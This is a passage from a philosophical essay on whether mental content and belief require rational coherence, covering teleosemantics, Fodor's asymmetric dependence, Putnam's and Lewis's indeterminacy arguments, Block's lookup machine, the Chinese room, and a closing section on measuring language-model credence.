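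Particular charitable interpretations are much easier to test. If the error about Linda came from misreading "bank teller", clearer wording should have removed it, but it removed only some of it. If the ratings of theories about Diana came mostly from disbelievers, the correlation should have depended on them, and it did. Evidence can also affect the standard of rationality. In *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, Cameron (2013) argues that human limits and reasoning errors rule out the strict standard common in philosophy, and she adapts Cherniak's weaker one. A defender who makes this change has learned from the experiments, but one who lowered the standard after every new result would be protecting the claim from any possible evidence.

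Experiments like these can't show what happens below the required level, because participants have to understand the instructions before they can fail the task. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich described someone nearer the limit, Mrs T. The assassination of President McKinley had shocked her as a young woman, and in old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she didn't know what an assassination was, or whether McKinley was alive or dead. Her sentence still had its usual meaning in English, but it is hard to maintain that she still believed it.

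Stich's own example therefore supports the idea that having a belief requires having other, related beliefs. It is weaker evidence about rationality, because Mrs T had mainly lost knowledge. She might still have reasoned perfectly well about whatever she could remember.

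## Can there be content without rational coherence?

Mrs T's case suggests that a person can't keep a belief after losing all the beliefs related to it. But several philosophers have proposed theories on which each state gets its content separately, from its own links to things in the world, much as twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years. If one of these theories is right, a creature could have states with content while hardly reasoning at all, and the constitutive claim would be false for at least some kinds of content.

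### The frog and the pellet

When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, certain cells fire and the frog flicks out its tongue. It usually catches a fly, but it will also snap at a lead pellet that someone tosses past it. We can call the firing of these cells the snap signal. What the signal represents determines which of the frog's snaps are mistakes:

| If the signal represents | Edible fly | Edible beetle | Poisonous fly | Pellet |
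|---|---|---|---|---|
| something small, dark and moving | right | right | right | right |
| a fly | right | mistake | right | mistake |
| food | right | right | mistake | mistake |

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so it can never misrepresent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox has now caused her state, the state represents a cat or a small fox, and Joan is right. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "or" statement). To solve it, a theory has to pick out the causes that determine content without mentioning what anyone means or intends, because meaning is what the theory is supposed to explain.

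### What the signal is for

Fred Dretske began with indication. By his definition, a signal indicates that something is so if it is so and its probability, given the signal and suitable background conditions, is 1. Suppose the only small, dark, moving things in a pond are flies. The snap signal then indicates both a fly and something small, dark and moving. If children start tossing pellets, the probability of a fly given the signal drops below 1, so the signal no longer indicates a fly, even when one is there.

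A signal therefore can't indicate something false. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since things don't always perform their functions. A function can also single out one of the things a state depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that the height of a mercury column depends on both temperature and air pressure, so the same tube could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge.

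Nobody designed the frog, so the signal's function has to come from its history. If the signal helped the frog's ancestors because it indicated flies, then its function is to indicate flies, and snapping at a pellet is a mistake. But wherever the signal indicated flies, it also indicated small, dark, moving things. If seeds sometimes blew across the ancestral pond, the signal never strictly indicated flies. That would leave only the top row of the table, and the frog would be right about the pellet and wrong only if the signal fired with nothing there, perhaps because of a damaged nerve.

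Dretske also described functions that come from learning. A teacher might train a child until some state in the child responds to dogs. If a fox later triggers that state, the child has made a mistake. Fodor objected that a fox would also have triggered it on the last day of training, so we could equally say that the child had learned to represent anything that is either a dog or a fox. Replying that the teacher meant dogs would explain the content of the child's state by the content of the teacher's.

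Ruth Millikan looked instead at what uses a signal. David Papineau explains her approach in *Teleosemantics* (2016) with the alarm calls of monkeys. The monkey that calls is the signal's producer, and the monkey that responds is its consumer. The call represents the circumstance in which the response would help the consumer survive. In the frog, the consumer is the machinery that moves the tongue and swallows the catch. This machinery helped the frog's ancestors survive only when it put food in their stomachs, so the signal represents food, as in the bottom row. A signal set off by the pellet or the poisonous fly is therefore mistaken, but one set off by the beetle is correct.

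Those helpful occasions need not have been typical. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, explains that statistically normal causes vary too much to determine content, since a red face may be a sign of sunburn, exertion or embarrassment. Millikan's own example is the beaver, which slaps the water with its tail to warn others. The splash means danger even if most splashes are false alarms, because taking cover helped beavers only when there was danger.

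Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, denied that natural selection can distinguish between such descriptions. Suppose that all and only the flies in a wood are "ambient black nuisances". Being selected for catching flies still differs from being selected for catching black nuisances, but the frogs that caught one caught the other, and the number of offspring they left is the same under either description. Millikan and Karen Neander answered a similar objection, about rabbits that freeze when they see dogs, by pointing out that dogs eat rabbits and things that merely look like dogs don't. So only a description that mentions dogs explains why freezing helped. *Darwin and Disjunction* adds that foraging theory, which studies how animals find food, needs some descriptions of what an animal represents and not others.

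This reply counts against the content "small, dark and moving", since darkness does not nourish a frog. It also counts against "fly", because a beetle would have nourished the frog just as well. Evolutionary history can exclude some contents without giving the frog a concept as specific as ours.

### Which link depends on which?

Fodor's own theory doesn't depend on history. In his view, a state represents dogs if it meets three conditions:

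1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. If anything else causes it, that link depends on the link with dogs, and the link with dogs doesn't depend on it in turn.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so it isn't just a matter of which link came first.

Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. A fox at dusk makes someone think of a dog only because dogs make her think of dogs, but dogs would still do so if foxes never did. So the thought is about dogs, and she is mistaken when a fox causes it. The third condition deals with animals that Pavlov trained to salivate at a bell. The bell came to make them salivate only because food already did, but salivation doesn't mean food.

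On this theory, the frog's snap signal represents something small, dark and moving, because the link between flies and the signal depends on a more general link between such things and the signal. If every fly turned pale, flies would stop triggering the signal but dark pellets would still trigger it. If small, dark, moving things stopped triggering it, flies would stop too. The signal therefore isn't mistaken when a pellet triggers it, but it might be when a large bird in the distance does, since the bird can look the same as a speck nearby.

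But the links with specks and birds both depend on the pattern of light they cast on the frog's retina. The signal then seems to represent that pattern, and in that case the frog is right about the bird too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for thoughts about dogs, though that case is more complicated because people recognise dogs by many different sights and sounds. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised the further problem that an electrode in the brain could trigger almost any state directly, even if dogs or flies could not. The second condition would then fail, and the state would represent nothing.

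None of these theories is generally accepted, but according to all of them, the frog can represent something without inferring anything from it or having any other thoughts.

### Some companions or particular companions?

Davidson's argument from holism, on which attitudes come only in networks, would rule this out for beliefs. In *Holism* (1992), Fodor and Ernest Lepore distinguished two claims about such networks:

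- Anyone who has a given belief must have some other beliefs.
- There are particular other beliefs that anyone who has the given belief must have.

Even if every belief requires some other belief, it doesn't follow that there is a particular belief that all the others require, just as every chess player needs an opponent but there is nobody whom every chess player must play. Neither claim requires the beliefs to be rationally related. Perhaps any brain complex enough to have one belief will have many, as anyone who can write one sentence can write others. That would explain why nobody has just one belief, without making good reasoning part of the content of beliefs.

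A child may believe that there is a gun in the desk drawer while thinking that guns fire rays, and someone else may believe it while thinking that the desk is hollow. Someone can lack almost any one of the companion beliefs on Ludwig's list and still have this one. A defender of holism can answer that a believer needs enough of the companion beliefs, but no particular one. Cherniak proposed the same cluster structure for inferences.

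Fodor and Lepore would then ask which of a belief's companions contribute to its content. If all of them do, any change of mind changes every belief, and two people who disagree about anything share no beliefs. If only some do, we need a way to tell which, and Quine argued that there is no principled way to separate the beliefs that give a word its meaning from the rest. The defender can reply that "enough" is vague and that people can share a belief if their networks of belief are sufficiently alike. Davidson had already given up any definite list of principles, so he loses little by this reply. But he still has to show that causal links couldn't supply the content when the network is too thin or disorderly.

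### A part of the mind that reasons badly

Gibson bases his irrational module on Freud's account of infancy, in which a hungry baby's wish for milk produces an image of being fed. The module always works like this, by turning a wish for something into a representation that the thing is present. Gibson argues that it would violate three requirements he finds in Davidson:

- A thinker's underlying ability to reason must be sound. The module has a settled ability to reason badly.
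- Each division of the mind must be largely rational. The module is irrational in its normal operation, without interference from another division.
- A thinker must be rational on the whole. Gibson imagines the module at an early stage of development, when it does most of the thinking there is.

Causal theories would explain how the module's states could still have content. Suppose actual feeding also produces the representation of being fed, and the wish can produce it only because feeding does. By Fodor's conditions, the representation is about being fed, and it is false when the wish produces it without any feeding.

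A critic might ask why the state represents being fed rather than wanting to be fed, since the wish reliably causes it. One natural answer is that the state calms the baby, as a meal would. But that answer relies on at least one sensible connection between the state and what the baby goes on to do. The module shows that states could keep their contents despite one thoroughly bad rule of inference, but not that they could keep them if every connection were equally bad.

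### Coarse contents and fuel gauges

Those who think content needs coherence can also point to the difficulty of saying exactly what the frog represents. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan argues that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out the fine-grained, determinate content we assume mental representations have.

Jade is another example. People surely had thoughts about jade even when they couldn't tell apart the two minerals that went by that name, jadeite and nephrite. But if a state responds to both minerals because they look the same, neither link depends on the other in only one direction, so by Fodor's conditions the state can't represent just jadeite or just nephrite. According to Adams and Aizawa, it can't represent jade in general either, because its link with jade would also break if its link with either mineral did.

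Inference can distinguish contents that causes alone cannot. A person who believes that a stone is jadeite, and that jadeite contains sodium, should expect to find sodium in it. If she believes only that it is jade, she needn't. The frog makes no comparable inferences that would distinguish "fly" from "food". However, this shows only that inference is necessary for contents as specific as ours. The frog's signal may have a less specific content, just as a map can represent a church without showing its denomination.

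A fuel gauge is a bigger problem for the causal theories. Its function is to indicate how much fuel is left, and it can be wrong if the float sticks, so it meets Dretske's requirements. Yet nobody thinks it believes the tank is empty. Unless a driver looks at it, its reading produces no expectation that the car will stop and no plan to find a petrol station. If the effects of the frog's signal are just as limited, the causal theories may have explained how something can represent without explaining how it can believe.

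### The rule and the linguist

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, drew a distinction that helps here. Subdoxastic states play a part in producing beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. He gives three examples:

- Speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical but usually can't say how. The states that store the grammar are subdoxastic.
- In experiments by Béla Julesz, each eye saw a copy of the same random pattern of dots. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The visual system must register the shift, but people notice only the depth.
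- E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of a girl, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. They found her more attractive in that one, but generally couldn't identify any difference between the two.

According to Stich, beliefs differ from subdoxastic states in two ways. People can normally report their beliefs and become conscious of them. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Subdoxastic states are largely isolated, because they affect only a narrow range of beliefs.

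Suppose a linguist's brain stores a rule of grammar, and she believes that if this rule is correct, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, even though she uses the rule whenever she speaks. If she comes to believe that the rule is correct, she probably will. The stored rule and the belief have something like the same content, but only the belief can combine with any of her other beliefs.

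Gilbert Harman had denied any such boundary. He argued that perception involves inference all the way back to the stimulation of the retina, and that this stimulation therefore counts as something the perceiver believes. Stich accepts that inference may well reach that far, but rejects Harman's assumption that only beliefs can take part in it. Stich thinks if psychologists called all these states beliefs, they would need a new word for the ones that are widely connected.

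### Coherence for belief, causes for representation

The distinction suggests a compromise in which a state can represent something because of its cause or function, however badly the system reasons. To be a belief, the state must also combine with the system's other commitments, mostly in ways that make sense.

The last requirement goes beyond what Stich says. He asks that beliefs have many inferential connections and allows that people make invalid inferences. But connections alone aren't enough. If a state supposedly meaning "The bay is empty" led to every conclusion, it would have many inferential connections, but it would no more function as the belief that the bay is empty than as the belief that it is full. Davidson's argument about the identity of attitudes supplies what is missing, though here it applies only to beliefs.

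Gibson objects to this kind of division. He doesn't share the intuition that beliefs must be accessible and integrated, and he notes that many psychologists call the hidden states in their theories beliefs. He also thinks it unlikely that propositional content has two entirely separate foundations. If causes can give content to the states of a module, why can't they do the same for beliefs? A defender of the compromise can accept that causes supply some content in both cases, and hold that coherence makes a state a belief and, as with jade, makes its content more precise. But this gives up part of Davidson's view, since coherence would no longer be the source of all content.

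The boundary won't be sharp either. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people put into words and the states that show up only in behaviour both fall short of ideal integration. Smith failed to combine two of his beliefs when he held a lighted match near a petrol tank, but a warning would have led him to combine them, and both beliefs guide him whenever he lights a bonfire. By contrast, a reminder would not let a speaker reason from a rule of grammar that she has only stored. The men in Hess's experiment fall in between, because a question about the girl's pupils might lead some of them to notice the difference. Stich suggests that the question would do this by creating a new belief rather than reviving an old one.

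### Parts and wholes

Haugeland was asking how to interpret whole systems, so he can accept much of this. His conditions for making sense include reliable sensors as well as rationality, and theories like Dretske's can help explain what makes a sensor's state a report of a rabbit. But he can't accept the causal theories as a complete account, because some meanings have no cause in the world. The number three doesn't make a calculator do anything, so the mark for three can't get its meaning by indicating that number.

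In the chapter *Interpretational Semantics*, Robert Cummins explains such meanings by the behaviour of the whole machine. A machine adds if we can assign numbers to its button presses and displays so that, whenever the presses stand for two numbers, the display normally stands for their sum. Nothing further makes the display represent a number. If someone crossed the display's wires, a shape like "5" would still mean five to us, but it might stand for a different number in the machine. Cummins adds that a fault in a bridge-playing program's procedures can prevent its data from representing an opponent's hand, even if the data need no correction.

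Even where belief isn't in question, some states have content only because of how the system uses them together. This joint use isn't rationality, since an adding machine has no goals to pursue and no tensions to remove. Cummins distinguishes this kind of representation from the contents of thoughts. Haugeland's rationality condition becomes relevant when we interpret the system as accepting things, wanting things or answering questions.

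So the rationality condition can't be a test for every kind of content, but a system that fails it entirely can't make up for that with good sensors. A weather station might have twenty accurate instruments whose readings never affect one another or anything the station does. Each reading would have content, but we could say that the station as a whole thinks it is about to rain only if we found something it does with the falling pressure and the rising humidity together.

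## Can a system be coherent and still mean nothing?

The readings in that weather station have content but don't work together. The reverse would be a system whose commitments fit together perfectly but which means nothing by them, or nothing in particular. If such a system is possible, coherence isn't sufficient for meaning, even if it may be necessary for belief. Haugeland didn't say in 1981 that it was sufficient, since rationality was only one of his conditions for making sense. But even all his conditions together might not be sufficient.

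### Three objects and six dictionaries

One worry is that a coherent system has too many good interpretations. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). A simple example is a world that contains only a dog called Rex, a cat called Tom and a ball. Rex chases Tom, and there is no other chasing. We can make a rival to the usual dictionary by giving each object a partner. Tom is Rex's partner, the ball is Tom's, and Rex is the ball's. Wherever the usual dictionary mentions an object, the rival mentions its partner.

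| Word | Usual dictionary | Rival dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" refers to | Rex | Tom |
| "Tom" refers to | Tom | the ball |
| "dog" applies to | Rex | Tom |
| "cat" applies to | Tom | the ball |
| "chases" applies to | Rex and Tom, in that order | Tom and the ball, in that order |

"Rex is a dog" is true under both dictionaries. It is true under the rival because "Rex" refers to Tom and "dog" applies to Tom. "Tom chases Rex" is false under both. "Something is neither a dog nor a cat" is true under both. The ball makes it true under one, and Rex makes it true under the rival.

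The trick works for any sentence. If f(x) is the partner of x, a name that usually refers to a now refers to f(a), and a predicate that usually applies to x now applies to f(x). A sentence combining the name and the predicate is true under the rival dictionary if and only if f(a) is the partner of something the predicate usually applies to. Since no two objects share a partner, that happens exactly when the predicate usually applies to a. Sentences with "all" and "some" also keep their truth values, because every object is the partner of something. Three objects can be assigned partners in 3! = 6 ways, including the usual dictionary, in which each object is its own partner.

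The match can also hold when the facts change. If "Rex" refers to Rex's partner and "dog" applies to the partners of dogs, then "Rex is a dog" will be true in the same circumstances as before. Gamester and Williams point out that any one-to-one mapping will do, so every scheme of reference has a vast number of alternatives that give each sentence the same truth-conditions.

In the arithmetic puzzle, a further line of output could rule out the scheme that exchanged five and six, because the signs for addition and subtraction kept their meanings. Here the predicates change along with the names, so no further sentence can decide between the schemes. The system draws the same consequences and runs into the same contradictions whichever scheme we use to interpret it.

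Davidson accepted a result of this kind. He compared the rival dictionaries to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. On his view, sentences still have definite truth-conditions, and only the reference of single words is indeterminate. The sentences would therefore still mean something, but it is hard to believe that there is no fact about whether "Rex" refers to a dog or a cat.

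### Karl and the seesaw

In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis raised a more damaging possibility, which affects whole thoughts as well as words. Haugeland noted that a "million different ideas and motives" might explain an act, but an interpreter can usually eliminate most of them by watching what the agent does next. Lewis's alternative interpretations fit everything the agent would ever do, so watching can't eliminate them.

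Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops Lewis's brief sketch with the story of Karl, who sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end so that the notes will fly up and he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich. But he would also hit it if he believed that the world is orderly only in a "bubble" extending a few hundred miles around him, and if he wanted to be rich in a world like that but didn't care what happens in normal ones.

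Further choices don't help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Karl values riches at 100 and poverty at 0, and thinks hitting the seesaw gives him a 90% chance of riches. The expected value of hitting it is 0.9 × 100 = 90. Now pair each normal world with a bubble world that is just like it near Karl, and swap the probabilities and values he gives to the two worlds in each pair. He now sees a 90% chance of riches in a bubble world, which he values at 100, so the expected value is still 90. The bubble must contain everything Karl perceives and does, so any evidence that rules out a normal world also rules out its partner. With either set of beliefs and values, Karl would therefore revise his beliefs at the same moments and make the same choices.

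This is Putnam's trick again, with possible worlds in place of objects. Ramsey's method of measuring belief and desire through bets can't detect the exchange, because it begins with prizes that someone has already described. If we offer Karl a bicycle, he may think of it as a bicycle in a bubble world.

The argument depends on how rational agents choose. Williams found that Lewis's version works under one theory of rational decision but fails under the one Lewis accepted, though Williams also suggests ways to extend it.

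### What is wrong with the bubble?

Lewis's own remedy appealed to natural properties, which group things that are really alike. Being an electron is highly natural. Being a dog is less so, but far more natural than being the partner of a dog under some arbitrary pairing. Lewis proposed that, other things being equal, the correct interpretation is the one that assigns more natural contents. This favours the usual dictionary, but a critic can ask why real similarities should determine what someone has in mind, since people often think about weeds and weekends, which aren't very natural categories.

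Williams holds in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the thinker most rational overall, both structurally and substantively. Structural rationality includes being consistent and taking the means to one's ends. Substantive rationality means responding well to reasons, for instance by believing what the evidence supports. The bubble believer is structurally faultless, but nothing he has seen suggests chaos over the horizon, and he has no good reason to want it there.

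The book deals with rival dictionaries in a related way. In *Reply to critics*, Williams explains that these "twisted" interpretations give unnatural denotations to the general concepts we use to frame hypotheses. Someone who generalised from such arbitrary groups of things would be reasoning badly. Naturalness may therefore matter to interpretation because reasonable thinkers look for natural groupings.

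Haugeland's rationality condition includes some substantive rationality, since it covers common-sense inferences of all kinds. Someone who has always found that dropped cups fall should expect them to fall in the next country too. But an interpreter who relies on the condition must have a view about what it is reasonable to infer and to want. Broome had to make a similar judgement before he could say whether Maurice's holiday preferences were circular. Williams takes facts about what is reasonable as given and doesn't explain them in other terms.

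The remaining remedy is to say that "Rex" refers to the dog because the dog causes people to use the name. Haugeland's requirement of reliable sensors doesn't provide this link between the name itself and the object, because it requires only that reports be correct, and the rival dictionary makes the same reports correct. Putnam objected that "'Rex' refers to whatever causes its use" is one more sentence, and we can reinterpret its words like any others. Lewis and others answered that the causal link fixes the reference by existing, whether or not anyone states it. This seems right. The Tortoise in Carroll's story illustrates the same distinction between a statement and what it describes, because he accepted a statement of the rule but never followed it.

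However, causes alone don't determine the content of every thought. Williams's puzzle arises even though he allows Karl's perceptions and actions their ordinary contents. Karl's contact with the seesaw doesn't by itself determine what he thinks about places he will never visit.

### Aunt Bertha's replies

All these arguments concern which content a coherent system has. Ned Block's example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* is meant to show that a system could talk sensibly without having any thoughts. He asks us to imagine every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. A large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and stores them in a machine.

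1. The questioner types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The questioner types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints the next sentence, and so on.

The machine can respond sensibly to anything the questioner might type, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters thought of them. The machine's sentences mean something in English, and the programmers meant something by them, but the machine, like an atlas, doesn't mean anything by them.

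The machine meets Haugeland's rationality condition if the condition requires only dispositions to produce suitable sentences. Suppose the questioner says that Bertha's corner shop burned down last night, and later asks where she will buy her milk. The machine will mention another shop. If the questioner then explains that it was the chip shop that burned down, the machine will print something like "Oh good, I'll go to the corner shop after all." It seems to have drawn an obvious consequence, adjusted a plan and given up a mistaken commitment, and it would have done as well with any other news.

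The machine fails a stricter version, which requires the commitments themselves to produce the replies. Bertha's belief that the shop burned down would affect what she said about milk, her morning walk and the owner, and all those replies would change if she lost it. The programmers, however, stored each of the machine's replies separately, so changing one leaves the others as they were. The machine's place in its list of conversations does depend on the news and determine the replies, but it depends equally on every other word typed so far. If the questioner had opened with "Hi" instead of "Hello", the same news would have led to a quite different place. So nothing in the machine is *the* commitment that the shop burned down, available to combine with others as Stich thought beliefs must be.

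The stricter version agrees with Block's conclusion that identical behaviour can be intelligent or not, depending on the processing behind it. Block claims only that at least one kind of process, looking up someone else's replies, doesn't produce intelligence, and he admits he can't say exactly what "richness" of processing it lacks. He thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians were intelligent just because they processed information differently from us.

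Block argues that giving the machine eyes and hands would not expose it, because sense organs distinguish only finitely many stimuli in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a suitable response to every sequence of stimuli as well. The resulting robot would act like a person in every situation while still only looking up what to do.

Nobody could build even the typing version. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation needs 100 of them, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible to refute a claim about what intelligence is. But since no machine of ordinary size could store all those conversations, an hour of sensible replies to unexpected questions gives an interpreter good evidence that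 a system is doing more than looking up stored replies, unless the questioner is easily satisfied.

Block's second machine is harder to judge. It computes the movements of every particle in someone's body and uses the results to control a robot that acts as that person would. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either. But if the simulated brain contains a single pattern that affects simulated thoughts about milk, walks and shopkeepers, the stricter version of the condition gives no reason to agree with him.

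### The man with the rule book

John Searle's Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), has more internal structure than Block's list. In the version that Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss, the room receives and sends out Chinese sentences. It contains common-sense knowledge written in Chinese, and rules in English for working out a reply from the question and the stored knowledge. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits inside and follows the rules. The replies are fluent, but he doesn't understand them. Since a computer running the program would also just follow rules about the shapes of symbols, Searle concluded that no computer understands a language merely by running a program.

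Haugeland agrees that Searle wouldn't understand Chinese, but thinks this is beside the point. Searle is playing the processor, and nobody had claimed that the processor would understand anything. The hope was that the whole system would. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and the stored sentences. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Suppose someone passes Searle a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire. He works through the rules, writes back the Chinese for "Thank you, I'm leaving at once", and stays in his chair. His own commitments, which are in English, have no connection with those we would attribute to whatever is answering in Chinese. On Cherniak's view, this fragmentation is so severe that we might do better to speak of two minds in one body. If so, Searle's sincere report that he understands nothing is about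 only one of them.

Requiring a system to be disposed to infer and revise doesn't exclude Searle's Chinese room, because its rules could add consequences to the stored knowledge and withdraw sentences that conflicted with new ones. Searle thinks the room would still lack understanding, because he believes understanding depends on the particular causal powers of brains. Someone who disagrees can point to a more ordinary defect, which is that the simulated Chinese speaker promises to leave but can't, and has never seen a fire.

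### What a typed conversation leaves out

Davidson made this lack of contact his main objection in *Turing's Test* (1990). In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. Davidson simplified the test by removing the person and asking the questioner to decide whether the remaining object thinks.

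Suppose the object being tested answers in perfect English and shows a wide knowledge of the world. Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and that some thinker must be responsible. But the thinker may be a programmer who understood the words, connected them with things, and gave the object only rules for connecting words with other words. The questioner can't tell whether this is so, because she sees the object's sentences but not what they respond to. Davidson complains that the test hides too much of what is outside the object, and he doesn't want to look inside it.

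When we exchange letters with a stranger, we have the same limited evidence and still know what she means. Davidson thinks this is because we know she is a person, and so can assume that she learned her words in the usual way, among the things they stand for. We can't assume this about an unknown object, so an interpreter has to be able to see it and watch it respond to things they both perceive.

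The argument so far is about evidence, but Davidson adds that meaning itself requires a suitable history. A computer with a camera might print "That's a dog" whenever a dog walked by, but if it came programmed to do this and had never encountered dogs before, he sees no reason to think it means anything. He also imagines lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and by chance creating an exact physical copy of him. The copy seems to recognise his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English, but Davidson says it has no thoughts because it has never dealt with the things it seems to be talking about.

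If he is right, the copy is a clear case of a coherent system that means nothing. It is as ready as Davidson himself to draw consequences and remove contradictions, and its insides are the same as his. But many people will find it easier to believe that the copy has thoughts than that history matters so much. If it asks for the butter at breakfast and then spreads some on its toast, it would be odd to say that it has no idea what butter is. Davidson's verdict is more convincing for memories, since the copy can't remember a wedding it didn't attend. He doesn't think that the need for a history rules out thinking machines, but they would have to learn from the world as we do.

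### When a deer turns into a cow

Haugeland came to think that a system must care whether it has got objects right, as well as being in contact with them. He developed this view in *Truth and Rule Following* (1998), and *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains it with an example. Someone sees a deer across a field, walks closer, and sees a cow in the same place. The two observations conflict only given that deer don't turn into cows.

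Haugeland therefore distinguished two sorts of skill. Mundane skills let us recognise things and deal with them, such as telling a deer from a cow or a rook from a bishop. Constitutive skills let us tell whether the results meet the standards for what is possible for things of that kind. These standards allow many observations to "gang up on" a single one that doesn't fit. After several close looks at a cow, the walker can conclude that it was a mistake to identify it as a deer.

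This works only if the walker holds on to the standard. If she accepted that deer sometimes turn into cows, no observation would count against another, and nothing she reported could be wrong. Haugeland thought that she must find out what caused the conflict and correct it or, if that keeps failing, give up the whole way of describing things. Agreement with other people isn't enough. If everybody greets by bowing, then bowing is a greeting, but everybody could be wrong about whether that animal is a deer.

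In the interview with Pagondiotis, he described two kinds of responsibility in science. Ordinary responsibility means caring whether theory and observation agree, and working to resolve any conflict. The deeper kind means facing the possibility that the theory must be given up, even after a career spent on it. He held that the distinctively human form of original intentionality requires both kinds, the deeper one at least sometimes and in some people.

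Under the 1981 account, a system met the third part of the rationality condition if it tended to drop one of any two conflicting commitments. A version of Doyle's program could handle the missing milk by deleting whichever record is shorter. Its records would soon become consistent, so it would meet this requirement, but the contents of the fridge would have no influence on which record survived. On the later view, this doesn't count, because the system must be committed in the sense of being dedicated, not merely of accepting or wanting something. It must remove the conflict because it is trying to be right about the milk, which will often mean checking the fridge again.

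Haugeland was confident that computers can't have dedication. A person can refuse to follow a rule out of love or conscience, he said, but a computer can't refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority. He called it "absurd, and even vile" to suggest that people who refuse are only following a higher-priority rule of their own. He states this conviction more than he argues for it. It is also unclear how anyone could recognise dedication. If it consists in checking again, holding to standards under pressure and abandoning them only after repeated failure, it is a more demanding pattern of behaviour, which a machine might display. An interpreter can't tell who has dedication if it is something beyond any such pattern.

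Another objection is that Haugeland asked too much of simple creatures. He imagined a species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous. He saw no grounds for saying that a healthy bird that rejects a rare harmless butterfly has mistaken it for a poisonous one. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, disagrees and argues that the bird uses yellow as a sign of poison, and that this time the sign has misled it even though the bird is working properly.

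Toribio contrasts the bird with Joe, a trained logician who knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St Louis, yet says that St Louis is larger than London. We can ask Joe for his reasons and tell him that he should have done better, which would be pointless with the bird. She concludes that biological theories can explain error, but not error that someone is answerable for. If she is right, Haugeland's later condition applies to the kind of content Joe has, and the bird has a simpler kind.

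*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland made the standards immune to correction. If all the things we call cats turned out to be robots, he would have to say that there had never been any cats, because one of our standards was that cats are animals. It seems more natural to say that there were cats all along and we were wrong about them. The paper suggests letting observations correct the standards as well as letting the standards correct observations.

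The same article finds a worse problem when rationality is the standard and beliefs are the objects. An illegal chess move isn't a move at all, so if irrational beliefs were like illegal moves, nobody could have an irrational belief. Yet almost everyone's beliefs contain some inconsistency. Haugeland's 1981 wording avoids this problem because it requires only a tendency to remove tensions. His later view can avoid it too, if thinkers must refuse to tolerate incompatible results only once they have considered them together, as Lewis eventually did with his beliefs about Nassau Street.

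## How coherent are current language models?

An interpreter has to work out what a language model accepts before she can ask whether it tolerates incompatible commitments. A language model is a program that takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train it on a vast amount of text, and usually train it further to give helpful and truthful answers. Researchers have to infer the model's commitments from what it writes, from its probabilities or from what happens inside it, because there is no list of them to look up.

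### Is the museum open on Mondays?

The simplest way to find out what a model accepts is to ask it, but its answer can change when the question is reworded, or even when it is repeated, because the model picks tokens partly at random. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) therefore treats a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, and measures how far its answers agree across contexts. If a model's answers place Paris in France whatever else is in the conversation, they are better evidence that it accepts this than a single answer would be.

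Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, use the probabilities instead. They propose a measure of a model's credence, meaning how strongly it believes something. We ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and look at the probability of each possible reply:

credence in p = probability of assent ÷ (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

Assent covers "Yes", "Sure" and other ways of agreeing, and dissent covers "No", "Never" and other ways of disagreeing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we ask a model whether a museum is open on Mondays. It gives a probability of 0.50 to "Yes", 0.04 to other ways of agreeing, 0.17 to "No" and 0.01 to other ways of disagreeing. The remaining 0.28 goes to replies such as "I can't check opening times". Its credence that the museum is open on Mondays is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.18) = 0.75. Without the division, the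 figure would be 0.54, and the model would look undecided although it is three times as likely to agree as to disagree. Counting only "Yes" and "No" is simpler and gives almost the same result here.

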